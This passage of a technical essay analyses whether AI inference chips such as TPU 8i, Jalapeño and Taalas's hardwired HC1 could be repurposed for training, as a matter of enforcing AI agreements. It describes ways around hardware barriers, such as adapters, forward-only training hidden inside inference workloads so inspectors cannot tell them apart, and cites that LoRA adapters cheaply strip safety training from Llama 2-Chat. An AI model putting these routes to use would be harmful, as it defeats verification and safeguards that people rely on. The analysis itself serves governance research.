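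The links between chips run at 19.2 terabits per second in both TPU 8t and TPU 8i, and only their arrangement differs, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. TPU 8t keeps the three-dimensional grid, which suits training because the chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, with each row closed into a ring, a message may need 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8) to reach the farthest chip. TPU 8i's arrangement, which Google calls Boardfly, needs no more than seven. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that in mixture-of-experts models any chip may have to send a token to any other, so the hops add delay.

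TPU 8i also drops the SparseCores, small processors that handle irregular look-ups in large tables. Google first built them to train recommendation systems. The chip replaces them with an engine that quickly combines partial results from different cores, which inference requires for every token it generates. Gradient synchronization in training also adds up partial results, but with far more data and across many chips.

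By a rough estimate, all this would do little to hinder an owner who wanted to pretrain. Ironwood performs 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 8-bit, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit formats usually doubles the speed again. If TPU 8i follows this pattern, its 16-bit peak is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1,024 of these chips achieved 40 percent of their peak, about what Meta got from its GPUs, they would need about ten weeks to perform the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Llama 3 70B. Their combined HBM, about 295 TB, is more than 250 times the size of that model's training state.

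Most of what Google reserved for its training chip, the TPU 8t, is outside the processor. A network called Virgo can connect more than 134,000 of these chips, and a direct path from storage to memory brings in training data faster. These features matter a great deal for frontier models, but an owner with enough money could also build a network to connect inference chips.

### Groq, Etched and OpenAI

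Other companies have designed inference chips without a training chip to share parts with, so they had more freedom to leave things out.

Groq, an American company, left HBM and all other external DRAM out of its first chip. The chip keeps everything in about 230 MB of on-chip memory (SRAM), which is very fast but takes up a lot of area. A 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits needs at least 304 of these chips just for its weights, and its full training state of 1,120 GB would need almost 4,900. If host computers kept the optimizer's three 32-bit numbers for each weight, the chips would have to hold only the 16-bit weights and gradients, and about 1,200 would be enough, plus some for activations.

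SRAM is as easy to rewrite as DRAM, and the chip can calculate in 16-bit floating point as well as 8-bit integers. Groq's omission of DRAM thus makes training expensive by multiplying the number of chips needed. Inference with large models is expensive for the same reason, but decode benefits greatly from the faster memory.

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that leaves out flexibility by running only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It can't run many older kinds of network, but an owner who wanted to train a new frontier model would most likely choose a transformer anyway. Etched announced 144 GB of HBM for each chip, so a server with eight of them has enough memory for the 1,120 GB of training state.

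Whether Sohu could perform a transformer's backward pass depends on how much of the design is fixed. The large multiplications are the same as in the forward pass. The smaller functions between them are not. Attention, for example, uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into a list of shares p that add up to one. If g is the list of error signals arriving from above, the signal that has to go down to score i is

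pᵢ · (gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ)

A general vector unit can easily calculate this from multiplications, a sum and a subtraction, but a chip would lack this capability if it instead had a circuit that could only turn scores into shares. Its owner could still send this small part of the work to another processor, as with TPU v1, though that would take more time.

Etched's chips have very large multiplication grids, which can require large batches to stay busy, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. This feature too favours training over inference, because training always supplies large batches and decode often does not.

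Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom, is the most recent of these designs. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a "blank-slate design" for running large language models rather than an adaptation of an older general-purpose chip. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), the chip isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers.

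Little in Jalapeño's hardware would prevent training, however. The chip uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Its matrix engine works with formats such as MXFP4, in which small groups of 4-bit numbers share a scale, and its vector cores calculate in 32-bit floating point, which an optimizer would need. OpenAI's engineers showed Shan and colleagues the chip running the 1993 computer game Doom and a 32-bit simulation of a flowing liquid. Neither involves language models, so the chip must be programmable well beyond its stated purpose.

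TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* explains that the weights are loaded once and stay in place while data streams past them. This describes only the order of work inside the matrix engine, an arrangement that Google's training chips also use. The weights can still be changed, because they come from rewritable HBM.

Jalapeño's links are also more than fast enough for training. Each rack holds 128 chips, and up to 16 racks form a group of up to 2,048 chips. Each chip can send 200 GB per second to other racks, so a whole rack can send 25,600 GB per second. Scher and Thiergart calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B required 131 GB per second from each group of 128 GPUs, about half a percent of that capacity. If the rack finished each training step ten times as quickly as Meta's GPUs, it would need about 5 percent.

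OpenAI did limit the arithmetic speed of its inference chip, Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues compare Jalapeño's 700 watts with 900 to 1,150 watts for each of the similarly sized processors in Nvidia's Rubin, and see no need for OpenAI to raise the power of an inference chip. An improved version of Jalapeño, already in production, performs 13.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, against 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for one Rubin processor. Software may be the larger obstacle to training, because OpenAI writes the chip's programs almost by hand and would need new ones for the backward pass. But AI now writes much of this code, and OpenAI's coding model, Codex, ported the game Doom to the chip from prompts alone.

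### Grading the omissions

| Chip | Memory | Number formats | Links between chips | Programmability | Main omissions for training | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 8 GB that the chip can only read, 28 MB on the chip | 8- and 16-bit integers, 32-bit sums | None | About a dozen instructions, fixed functions between layers | Path for writing weights, floating point, links | Cost penalty, extreme |
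| TPUv4i | HBM, plus 128 MB of shared on-chip memory | BF16, 32-bit floating point, 8-bit integers | Two-dimensional grid | Same core as the training chip | Second core, larger network | Cost penalty, about twofold in chips |
| TPU 8i | 288 GB HBM, 384 MB on the chip | 4-bit floating point and wider | 19.2 terabits per second | Standard AI software, including training | Some arithmetic, very large pods | Cost penalty, small |
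| Groq's first chip | About 230 MB on the chip | 8-bit integers, 16-bit floating point | Direct links | General, with the timing fixed in advance by software | Large memory | Cost penalty, large |
| Etched's Sohu | 144 GB HBM | 8-bit floating point | Eight chips per server | Transformers only | Possibly derivatives of fixed functions | Cost penalty, or a missing capability where functions are fixed |
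| Jalapeño | HBM4 | MXFP formats, 32-bit in the vector cores | 6.4 terabits per second, up to 2,048 chips | General | Some arithmetic, training software | Cost penalty, small |

The designers left these circuits out rather than building and then disabling them, because leaving them out saves much more area and power. TPU v1, the oldest of these chips, also has the highest barrier to training. Its designers could leave out so much because the models it ran were tiny by current standards, with between 5 million and 100 million weights.

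### Why the training features came back

Floating point returned to inference chips partly for the reasons Google gave with the TPUv4i, and it has since come to need much less circuitry. The 4-bit and 8-bit formats in new inference chips keep an exponent but have very few digits, so they cover a wide range of values with small circuits. Training chips have adopted the same formats. For example, both the TPU 8t, built for training, and the TPU 8i, built for inference, offer 4-bit floating point.

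Designers brought large, fast memory back to inference chips because language models have so many weights and because the KV cache grows with every token. The cache of Llama 3.1 70B would fill TPU v1's 24 MB buffer after about 75 tokens. The rest would have to go into main memory, which TPU v1 could not write to. Designers also brought back fast links between chips because the largest models have to be divided among many of them.

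Designers restored programmability because models keep changing. *Ten Lessons* named flexibility as crucial for inference chips. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI later decided against separate chips for prefill and decode, the two phases of inference, because the balance between them shifts over time, and a chip built for one phase can sit idle while the other falls behind.

Jouppi and colleagues suggest six features that may come to define the training chips of the 2020s, but the list describes modern inference chips almost as well. The features are grids of multipliers, narrow floating-point formats with a wide range, HBM, custom high-speed links, on-chip memory under software control, and vector units. TPU 8i appears to have all six. Jalapeño has five, with an automatic cache instead of software-controlled memory. A cache doesn't rule out training, since GPUs have caches too and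 train most of the world's models.

To run a transformer's attention, a chip must multiply two sets of its own results, which TPU v1 could not do without help from its host. The chip relates a new token to the earlier ones by multiplying numbers it has just computed from that token by the keys in its cache, which it has also computed. Neither factor is a weight. The gradient dW = dy·xᵀ is a multiplication of the same kind, and attention in standard notation is also written with the keys transposed, as x is in the gradient.

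A designer could still build one circuit that multiplies only by stored weights and another that handles only attention. The attention circuit could multiply any computed numbers together unless its size or wiring restricted it. The start-up Taalas fixes the weights themselves in the first kind of circuit, which is a more drastic omission than any in the table.

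## Chips whose weights cannot be rewritten

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, makes chips that can each run only one model. The first, the HC1, appeared in February 2026. It stores the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM, so its owner can never replace them. But the chip also has some SRAM, which an owner might be able to use for small-scale training.

### Weights as wiring

A mask is the stencil a factory uses to print one layer of a chip, and mask ROM stores data in the stencil's pattern. Tekmos' *the design of a masked rom* describes a simple version with one transistor for each bit. If the factory has joined a transistor to an output wire with a small metal contact, the wire drops to zero when the chip selects that transistor. Without the contact, the wire stays at one. Changing the bit would mean adding or removing a contact inside a finished chip.

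One transistor can also store more than one bit. *Two bits per transistor* (2018) explains that each ROM cell in Intel's 8087, an arithmetic chip introduced in 1980 for the original IBM PC, held one of four values. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic names the merging of storage and computation as one of the company's three core principles. He told The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and also does the multiplication. SRAM usually needs six transistors per bit, or 24 for the same weight, plus more for the multiplier.

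Bajic told The Next Platform that Taalas first turned to ROM because it saw no other way to deliver a product on a predictable schedule, and realised only later that the approach was even better than expected. The weights are inside the circuits that use them, so the chip needs no HBM and avoids the per-token weight fetches that slow decode on other chips. Bajic gives its speed as 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. heise online measured almost 16,000 with the company's public chatbot in *AI inference cast in silicon*, which cites about 230 for Nvidia's H200 running the same model. *Taalas HC1* puts the cost at about 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with 10 cents at Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips.

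Taalas's chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, and does so with some loss of quality because Taalas rounded the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. To run a different model, Taalas has to change two of the chip's metal layers and have TSMC manufacture new chips. This takes about two months from receiving the weights to having working cards. According to The Next Platform, Taalas says that training a model costs about 100 times as much as making a reasonable volume of custom chips for it.

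An agreement on AI could use this dependence on a factory. An owner of ordinary inference chips can load any model onto them, including one trained in secret, but an owner of HC1 chips would have to order new chips to run a different model, and whoever controls the factory could refuse.

### HC2 and the purchase by AMD

As of February, Taalas planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on its existing platform in the spring and a frontier model on a second generation, the HC2, in the winter. Bajic promised standard 4-bit floating-point weights for the HC2, which should reduce the loss of quality. The company told The Next Platform that its next generation could hold 20 billion weights per chip. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would then need 34 chips. Each would hold some of the layers and pass its results to the next over PCI Express, the standard connection between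 a graphics card and a PC.

AMD agreed to buy Taalas on 6 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) described the HC1 as a first test chip. AMD's announcement (2026) does not mention the HC2 or give a date for any product. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about 2.9 billion dollars, of which up to 1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. Three days later, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) said it was still unclear how AMD would combine the technology with its other products. The HC2 therefore remains a plan, so the technology has to be judged by the HC1.

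AMD intends to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. Instinct GPUs can train models, so a server with both kinds of chip could be used for training even if its hardwired chips couldn't train.

### The array runs in one direction

The HC1 cannot do pretraining or full fine-tuning, because both update the model's weights and the chip stores those weights in ROM. Training an adapter leaves them fixed but still requires a backward pass through them, which may be a second obstacle.

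The backward pass multiplies the error by the transposed weights, dx = Wᵀ·dy. This is easy on a GPU, which reads the weights from memory and can read them in either order. A hardwired array is wired for only one direction. Each input runs along a column, past all the weights that multiply it, and an adder at the end of each row sums the products for one output. For the transposed multiplication, the error signals would have to enter along the rows, and adders would have to sum the products at the ends of the columns. To support both directions, a designer would have to add a second set of wires and adders for the same weights, or a second copy of the weights.

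Taalas has not explained whether the HC1 can multiply in both directions. Neither Bajic's announcement nor the company's interview with The Next Platform mentions it. Taalas has filed at least 14 patents but keeps the exact workings of its array secret. A user in the Tildes forum thread *chat jimmy a nearly instantaneous ai chatbot* quotes one of these patents, which describes training the model on a large server network and then putting it on a smaller chip. Inference needs only one direction, so Taalas probably left out the other if it wanted to save area.

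An owner might get around this using only forward multiplications. If one input is 1 and the others are 0, the array outputs one column of W. In the earlier example of a tiny layer, W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), so the input (1, 0) produces (2, 0) and the input (0, 1) produces (1, 3). If another circuit multiplies each column's entries by the matching entries of the error signal (1, −1) and adds up the products for each column, it gets 2 and −2, the same dx that the transposed table would give.

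The widest multiplication in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 inputs, so reading out all its columns takes 14,336 passes. At 17,000 passes per second, this would take less than a second, and each column can be used for a whole batch of texts. Finding a circuit to do the multiplications is harder. The best candidates are the attention circuits, since they already multiply numbers that the chip has computed.

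Taalas measured the HC1 with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. By the T/8D rule, attention over those 2,000 tokens in a model 4,096 wide takes about 6 percent as much arithmetic as the layers' other multiplications. If the attention circuits are only just fast enough for this, they would take about 16 times as long to carry the error back as the array takes for the forward pass. The chip would then train an adapter at very roughly 1,000 tokens per second, or about three hours for a dataset of 10 million tokens.

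This assumes that the owner can feed numbers into individual layers and reprogram the attention circuits. A designer could prevent both by letting only tokens enter and leave the chip, which would also make the weights harder to extract. The missing transpose is a weak barrier without this restriction, but a much stronger one with it. Even then, it would not stop methods that train an adapter using only forward passes. Anyone with a GPU and a copy of the weights, which are public for Llama, can also train the adapter on the GPU and load it onto the HC1.

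An owner who ignored the HC1's ROM and tried to pretrain a new model in its SRAM would be short of both memory and computing speed. The chip has 53 billion transistors. At six per bit, they would make about 1.1 GB of SRAM even if the chip contained nothing else, which is enough for the training state of a model with 69 million weights. A 70-billion-weight model has 1,120 GB of training state, so it would need more than 1,000 chips at that capacity, and several times as many in practice. The attention circuits perform an estimated 17 trillion operations per second, so matching one of the GPUs on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B would take about 24 HC1s, if the attention circuits can do this work at all.

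### What an adapter can teach

Bajic says the HC1 supports fine-tuning through adapters, which sit in the same SRAM as the KV cache. An adapter's size depends on its rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A. At rank 16, the adapter for a multiplication with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, while W has 16.8 million. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven multiplications each, some wider or narrower than this. Rank-16 adapters for all of them have about 42 million weights in total, half a percent of the model.

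At 16 bits, these weights take up 84 MB. The full training state, at 16 bytes per weight, takes about 670 MB. That is a lot for a chip without DRAM, because holding it in SRAM would take 32 billion of the HC1's 53 billion transistors. But the host computer could easily hold the optimizer state, and then only 84 MB of gradients and 84 MB of new weights would have to cross the connection at each step.

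That is little memory compared with what a language model can use for its KV cache. Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes 2 × 32 layers × 8 key/value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token. The adapter therefore takes as much memory as the cache for 640 tokens, and its full training state as much as the cache for 5,120 tokens. Any chip with enough memory to discuss a ten- to fifteen-page document can hold everything the optimizer needs for this adapter. The backward pass also needs memory for activations, but an owner can limit this by training on one short text at a time.

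How much such an adapter can learn depends mainly on how much information the training data contains. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on ordinary fine-tuning datasets. High-rank adapters learned about as quickly as full fine-tuning, while low-rank ones kept pace at first and then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. They kept learning after that, but learned less from each further example.

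Thinking Machines also offers a rule of thumb, based on earlier research, that a network can store about two bits per weight. The rank-16 adapter could then store 84 million bits. A language model's training text typically contains about one bit per token that the model can't already predict, so the adapter could memorise roughly 84 million tokens, which is plenty for most fine-tuning. Llama 3's pretraining used about 15 trillion tokens, or 180,000 times as many. The comparison is crude, since a model can learn something useful from text without memorising it, but a better estimate would hardly close such a wide gap.

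On an ordinary chip, an owner who has filled one adapter can add its product BA to W, start again with an empty adapter, and so gradually change the entire model. On a mask-ROM chip, W never changes, so everything the owner has taught the model must fit in the adapter memory at once. This is an advantage of ROM over a rule that only forbids full fine-tuning.

Within that limit, an adapter can still change a model's behaviour considerably. Even rank 1 was enough for the reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines tested, and adapters can also remove safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used them to make the model comply with nearly all the harmful requests it had previously refused, on one GPU and for less than 200 dollars. So an agreement could rely on the HC1's ROM to prevent pretraining, but not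 to prevent changes to the model's behaviour.

Where the adapters are placed also matters. Each layer has multiplications for attention and others in a larger block, the MLP, which processes each token separately. Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even when the attention adapters had twice the rank and about as many weights. A designer who wanted to allow small adjustments but limit new learning could therefore provide adapter memory only for attention. Bajic doesn't say what rank the HC1 supports or which layers can have adapters.

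### A chip without adapter memory

A designer could also leave out adapters. The chip would then be, in the words of *AI baked into silicon*, "frozen at the moment of manufacture". If the model had a flaw or a dangerous ability, the manufacturer could correct it only by making new chips. Customers would have to do without versions tailored to their field or company, or try to get the same effect with longer prompts, which take up cache and slow the answers. The supplier also could not use a small high-precision adapter to correct some of the errors introduced by rounding the weights.

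Buyers of a cheap chip might accept all this for a model they plan to replace within a year or so. A country that receives its AI under an agreement and can't order replacements from anyone else would find it harder to accept.

Removing the adapter memory might not prevent adaptation, because trained keys and values in the KV cache can serve the same purpose as adapters. The attention circuits would process them in the same way as keys and values computed from earlier text. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang trained a set of keys and values and left all of the model's weights unchanged. With about 0.1 percent as many adjustable numbers as the model had weights, they came close to the performance of full fine-tuning at describing tables in words.

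To rule this out, the designer would have to make sure that only the chip's own key and value circuits can write to the cache. The host would send and receive only token numbers, and it could never load a cache that it had saved or computed elsewhere. This would make ordinary use less efficient. Data centres often save the cache of a long document so that they don't have to process the document again for the next question, and some compute it on separate prefill machines. A closed chip would have to do all its own prefill and keep every conversation in its own memory. Its owner could still search for prompts that make the model behave differently, but text would give them much less control than millions of freely chosen numbers.

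### Between ROM and DRAM

Mask ROM can never be rewritten, so a supplier that used it would have to make a new chip for every model. The supplier could avoid this by using one of the many kinds of memory that can be rewritten, but only rarely or slowly.

Memory made of fuses, which the owner can write once, is the closest to mask ROM. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a history of read-only memory, fuse-based and erasable chips replaced mask ROM in prototypes and small production runs in the early 1980s. The factory can make identical blank chips and let the buyer write the contents. For an AI chip, this would save the two months and the special masks, but the factory would no longer control which model the chip runs. An owner who trained a model on other hardware could burn it into blank chips. Training in the fuses themselves is impossible, because a blown fuse cannot be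 restored.

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, stores data as electric charge behind a thin layer of insulation. Every erasure damages the insulation slightly, so each cell survives only a limited number of writes. Cells that hold one bit typically last about 100,000 writes, while the cheaper, denser cells that hold three bits typically last only 1,000 to 3,000.

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, mostly at 16.8 million tokens per step, which took roughly a million updates. If each update rewrote every weight in place, each memory cell would have to survive about a million writes.

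| Memory for the weights | Writes per cell | Time until failure with one update every 6.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | None after manufacture | No update possible |
| One-time fuses | 1 | No second update possible |
| Flash with three bits per cell | About 3,000 at best | 5 hours |
| Flash with one bit per cell | About 100,000 | 7 days |
| DRAM and SRAM | Practically unlimited | Outlasts the run of about 72 days |

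Flash seems a promising barrier to training because it survives only a limited number of rewrites. A country could load a new model onto its chips every week for decades without wearing them out, but a training run would destroy them within hours or days.

Flash wear may not prevent training, because the owner doesn't have to write every update to flash. The owner can keep the changing weights in DRAM for the whole run, together with the gradients and the optimizer state, and copy the finished model to flash at the end. A million updates then require only one write per cell. If the DRAM is too small, the owner can train an adapter in DRAM for a thousand steps, add its changes to the weights in flash, and start a new adapter. A million steps would then take a thousand writes per cell, which even cheap flash should survive. The model may learn less well this way than with full updates, but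 wear would no longer be the limit. The owner could also spread training over more chips, each with a little DRAM, until the whole training state fits.

Flash wear would therefore be a barrier to training only if all the other writable memory the chip could reach was small or closed to the owner. But those memory limits would then be the main obstacle, and the flash's limited life would add little.

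The flash now in development for AI would not keep a chip from training, because the chip would also have DRAM. High-bandwidth flash, which the memory maker SanDisk announced in 2025, stacks flash chips beside the processor in the same way that HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson recommend it for inference because it could offer ten times the capacity of HBM at a similar bandwidth. They suggest it for weights and for text that rarely changes, since flash wears out and is slow to write. The KV cache of an active conversation would stay in DRAM, and an owner could put training data there instead.

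*Managed-Retention Memory* (2025), by Legtchenko and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes a memory for inference that keeps data for only hours or days. The paper observes that HBM is better at writing than inference requires, but not good enough in density and reading speed. Several newer types of memory, which store data as magnetism or electrical resistance, have failed commercially, partly because their designers wanted them to keep data for ten years or more without power. Inference data doesn't need to last that long, so engineers could shorten retention to make cells that withstand more writes and perform better. Such a memory might write slowly, which would be a disadvantage for training. But the chip would have to rewrite data before it faded, so the memory could never be read-only.

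Inference also needs memory that can survive many writes. In the earlier example, the caches of 240 simultaneous conversations with Llama 3.1 70B fill 1,120 GB. If each conversation grows by 40 tokens per second, the chips write about 3 GB of new cache every second, enough to fill the whole space in six minutes. At that rate, each cell would have to survive about 440,000 writes over five years. This is the same order of magnitude as the million updates of a large pretraining run, and more than four times what the most durable ordinary flash can survive. A memory that wore out too soon for training would therefore also wear out too soon for the cache.

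A language-model chip can't do without the cache either. Without it, generating a 1,000-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would take roughly a thousand times as long, and the chip would still need writable memory for the keys and values of the layer it was working on.

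## Experiments in training with less memory or no backward pass

A chip that has little writable memory or can only run forward passes hinders standard training. Researchers have spent years developing methods that need less memory or no backward pass, mostly to train large models on a few affordable GPUs. Their experiments show how much of training's extra memory use an owner could avoid, and with what drawbacks.

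### Recomputing activations

A chip that stores only each layer's input recalculates the other activations during the backward pass, one layer at a time. It discards them before moving to the layer below, so it never holds the full activations of more than one layer.

Full recomputation, which Korthikanti and colleagues found took 39 percent more time, is often unnecessary. Recomputing only the attention tables adds about 7 percent and saves 70 percent of activation memory for GPT-3 and 65 percent for MT-NLG, a larger model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

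### Compressing the optimizer state

Adam's two running averages, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up half of the usual 16 bytes per weight. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021) stores them in 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. If these were spaced evenly across a whole table's range, a single outlier of 100 would put them about 0.8 apart, and everything smaller than 0.4 would round to zero. The method therefore divides the table into small blocks and scales each by its own largest number, so an outlier affects only its own block. The optimizer still calculates in 32 bits and compresses only what it stores. Models trained as well as before with unchanged settings, and the total falls to about 10 bytes per weight.

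Li, Chen and Zhu (2023) later halved the number of bits again, to 4, with comparable accuracy in *Memory Efficient Optimizers with 4-bit States*. *AdamPM* (2026) lets groups of weights share one average of the squared gradient, which cuts the memory for that average by 87.5 percent in groups of 8 and 93.75 percent in groups of 16. With AdamPM, Llama-type models of up to 1.3 billion weights pretrained about as well as with ordinary Adam.

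Compression adds little time if the software is good. In fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, *FlashOptim* (2026) reduced optimizer memory by 60 percent and peak memory, activations included, by 36 percent, without slowing the optimizer step in practice. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that the added time depends on the hardware, because unpacking the numbers takes time and may need specially written routines.

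*GaLore* (2024) reduces the optimizer's memory by storing fewer numbers rather than using fewer bits for each. The gradient of a large weight table often consists mostly of a few patterns, so GaLore uses a thin matrix P to compress the gradient G into a much smaller table, R = PᵀG. Adam keeps its averages only for R, and P then expands the resulting update to full size. *GaLore 2* (2025) reports that for a table with m rows and n columns and a rank of r, the optimizer stores 2nr + mr numbers instead of 2mn. With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 512, that is 6.3 million numbers instead of 33.6 million. Unlike an adapter, GaLore changes W itself, and it chooses a new P from time to time, so the model can learn more than one small set of patterns.

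*Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* (2026) measured memory use while pretraining a 7-billion-weight Llama model on one device. GaLore reduced it from 64.9 GB to 31.2 GB, including 12.6 GB for the full gradient, which the chip still has to compute. A method that updates only 2 of the 32 middle layers at a time needed 19.6 GB, little enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

GaLore's main drawback is that it loses any part of the gradient outside the chosen patterns, which makes the model worse, as *Fira* (2024) points out. The chip also needs time to find new patterns. *GaLore 2* lists real large-scale pretraining among the questions that the original method left open.

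### Keeping the training state elsewhere

An owner can also move the training state off the chip. *10Cache* (2025) describes two Microsoft systems that do this. ZeRO-Offload keeps the weights on the GPU and the optimizer state in the host computer's memory, and ZeRO-Infinity can move both to the host's memory or to solid-state drives.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, keep everything in host memory. The GPU receives the weights of one layer, does that layer's arithmetic and sends the gradients back, while the next layer's weights are being transferred. With 1.5 TB of host memory, a single H200 GPU trained models of up to 120 billion weights. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same maximum and concludes that host memory, not GPU memory, now limits training on one machine.

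The published speeds mostly compare one offloading system with another. MegaTrain is 1.84 times as fast as an older system on a 14-billion-weight model, and Horizon-LM is up to 12.2 times as fast on a smaller GPU. *MLP-Offload* (Cappello, 2025) found that moving the optimizer state in and out took up most of each training step, and made steps 2.5 times faster by using several storage routes at once. None of these figures shows how much slower offloading is than training on a machine with enough memory.

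A rough calculation suggests that the slowdown from sending weights from the host to the GPU can be small. A model with 120 billion 16-bit weights takes up 240 GB, and each training step sends all of the weights to the GPU twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. This takes 7.5 seconds over a connection of 64 GB per second. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second spends 1.8 milliseconds on each token, so the arithmetic takes longer than the transfers if a step covers more than about 4,200 tokens. The host would also have to run the optimizer quickly enough.

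At that speed, one GPU would need 57 years to pretrain the model on a trillion tokens. The owner would need many chips anyway to do the arithmetic, and each additional chip brings more memory. A small memory therefore raises the cost of training, but only modestly unless the designer also closes the chip's connection to outside memory.

### Two loss readings in place of a backward pass

All these methods still need the backward pass, but zeroth-order methods need only forward passes. They change the weights slightly at random, measure whether the loss rises or falls, and use the result to adjust the weights.

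The tiny layer from the first section, whose gradient has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2), shows how this works. The chip draws a random sign for each of the four weights, for example (+1, +1) and (+1, −1). It adds 0.01 times these signs to the weights and runs a forward pass, which gives a loss 0.04 higher than before. It then subtracts the same amounts from the original weights and runs another forward pass, which gives a loss 0.04 lower than the original. Dividing the difference between the two losses, 0.08, by the distance between each weight's two values, 0.02, gives a slope of 4. Multiplying this slope by each weight's sign gives the estimated gradient, with rows (4, 4) and (4, −4).

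The estimate is poor because all its numbers are too large and the third has the wrong sign. But another nudge would give an estimate with different errors, and the average of the estimates over all 16 possible combinations of signs is exactly the true gradient. Even a single nudge is useful, because it shows which way the loss falls along one random direction.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) made this old method practical for large language models. Storing a random number for each weight would double the memory, so the paper's program, MeZO, stores only the seed of the random number generator and regenerates the numbers when it needs them. Training then takes no more memory than inference. On one 80 GB GPU, MeZO could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights, compared with only 2.7 billion using the backward pass and Adam.

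Researchers tested MeZO on OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model from Meta, with 1,000 training examples for each of 11 tasks. The best of three MeZO variants beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it on seven tasks, using a twelfth of the memory. The comparison somewhat overstates MeZO's memory saving because the ordinary runs did not use activation recomputation.

MeZO took 20,000 steps of two forward passes each, while Adam took 625 steps. Two forward passes need four operations per weight and token, compared with six for Adam's forward and backward pass, so with equal batch sizes MeZO did about 21 times as much arithmetic as Adam. For a 30-billion-weight model it still used only half as many GPU-hours, because it ran on an eighth as many GPUs and each step was 7.7 times faster. Malladi and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the software and is not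 inherent in the method.

### Better results from more nudges

*FZOO* (2025) reported needing a third as many forward passes as MeZO on average. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) describes 1.5-SPSA, a method that takes few steps but tries about 160 nudges per step on a large batch. It also measures the loss at the unchanged weights to find how sharply the loss curves along each nudge, and takes smaller steps where it curves sharply.

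| OPT-13B, percent correct | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference between sentences (RTE) | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Pronouns (WSC) | Word senses (WiC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 58.8 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| MeZO, all weights | 91.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| 1.5-SPSA | 94.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 61.9 |
| Backward pass and Adam | 92.0 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 63.5 | 70.1 |

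1.5-SPSA beat training with a backward pass on three tasks, roughly matched it on BoolQ and clearly lost on WiC. Chaubard and colleagues did not retune the ordinary runs for large batches, so better tuning might erase the three wins. On SST-2, 1.5-SPSA took 70 steps and 179,000 forward passes. They compare this with 200,000 forward passes for MeZO, but Malladi and colleagues' own figure for MeZO on this model is only 40,000. 1.5-SPSA therefore improves accuracy and needs fewer sequential steps, since different chips can run the nudges within a step at the same time, but it does not save forward passes.

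Such training can also run inside ordinary inference software. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-14B with its main weights frozen. A complete training step took only 1.16 percent longer than the same amount of inference. The training passes can share batches with users' requests, so an inspector who saw only the chip's workload would have trouble telling training from inference.

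### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies use the same principle with scores instead of a loss. The computer makes many randomly altered copies of a model, called the population, runs each one on some tasks, and scores the results. It then adds up the random changes, each weighted by how far its copy scored above or below the average, and moves the model in that direction. This suits reinforcement learning, where a score is often the only feedback available.

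In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of seven Qwen and Llama models, each with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per update. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies raised Llama 3.1 8B from 8.1 to 61.2 percent correct, while the best of the standard reinforcement-learning methods, which use the backward pass, reached 51.3 percent. Evolution strategies also beat those methods on the other six models.

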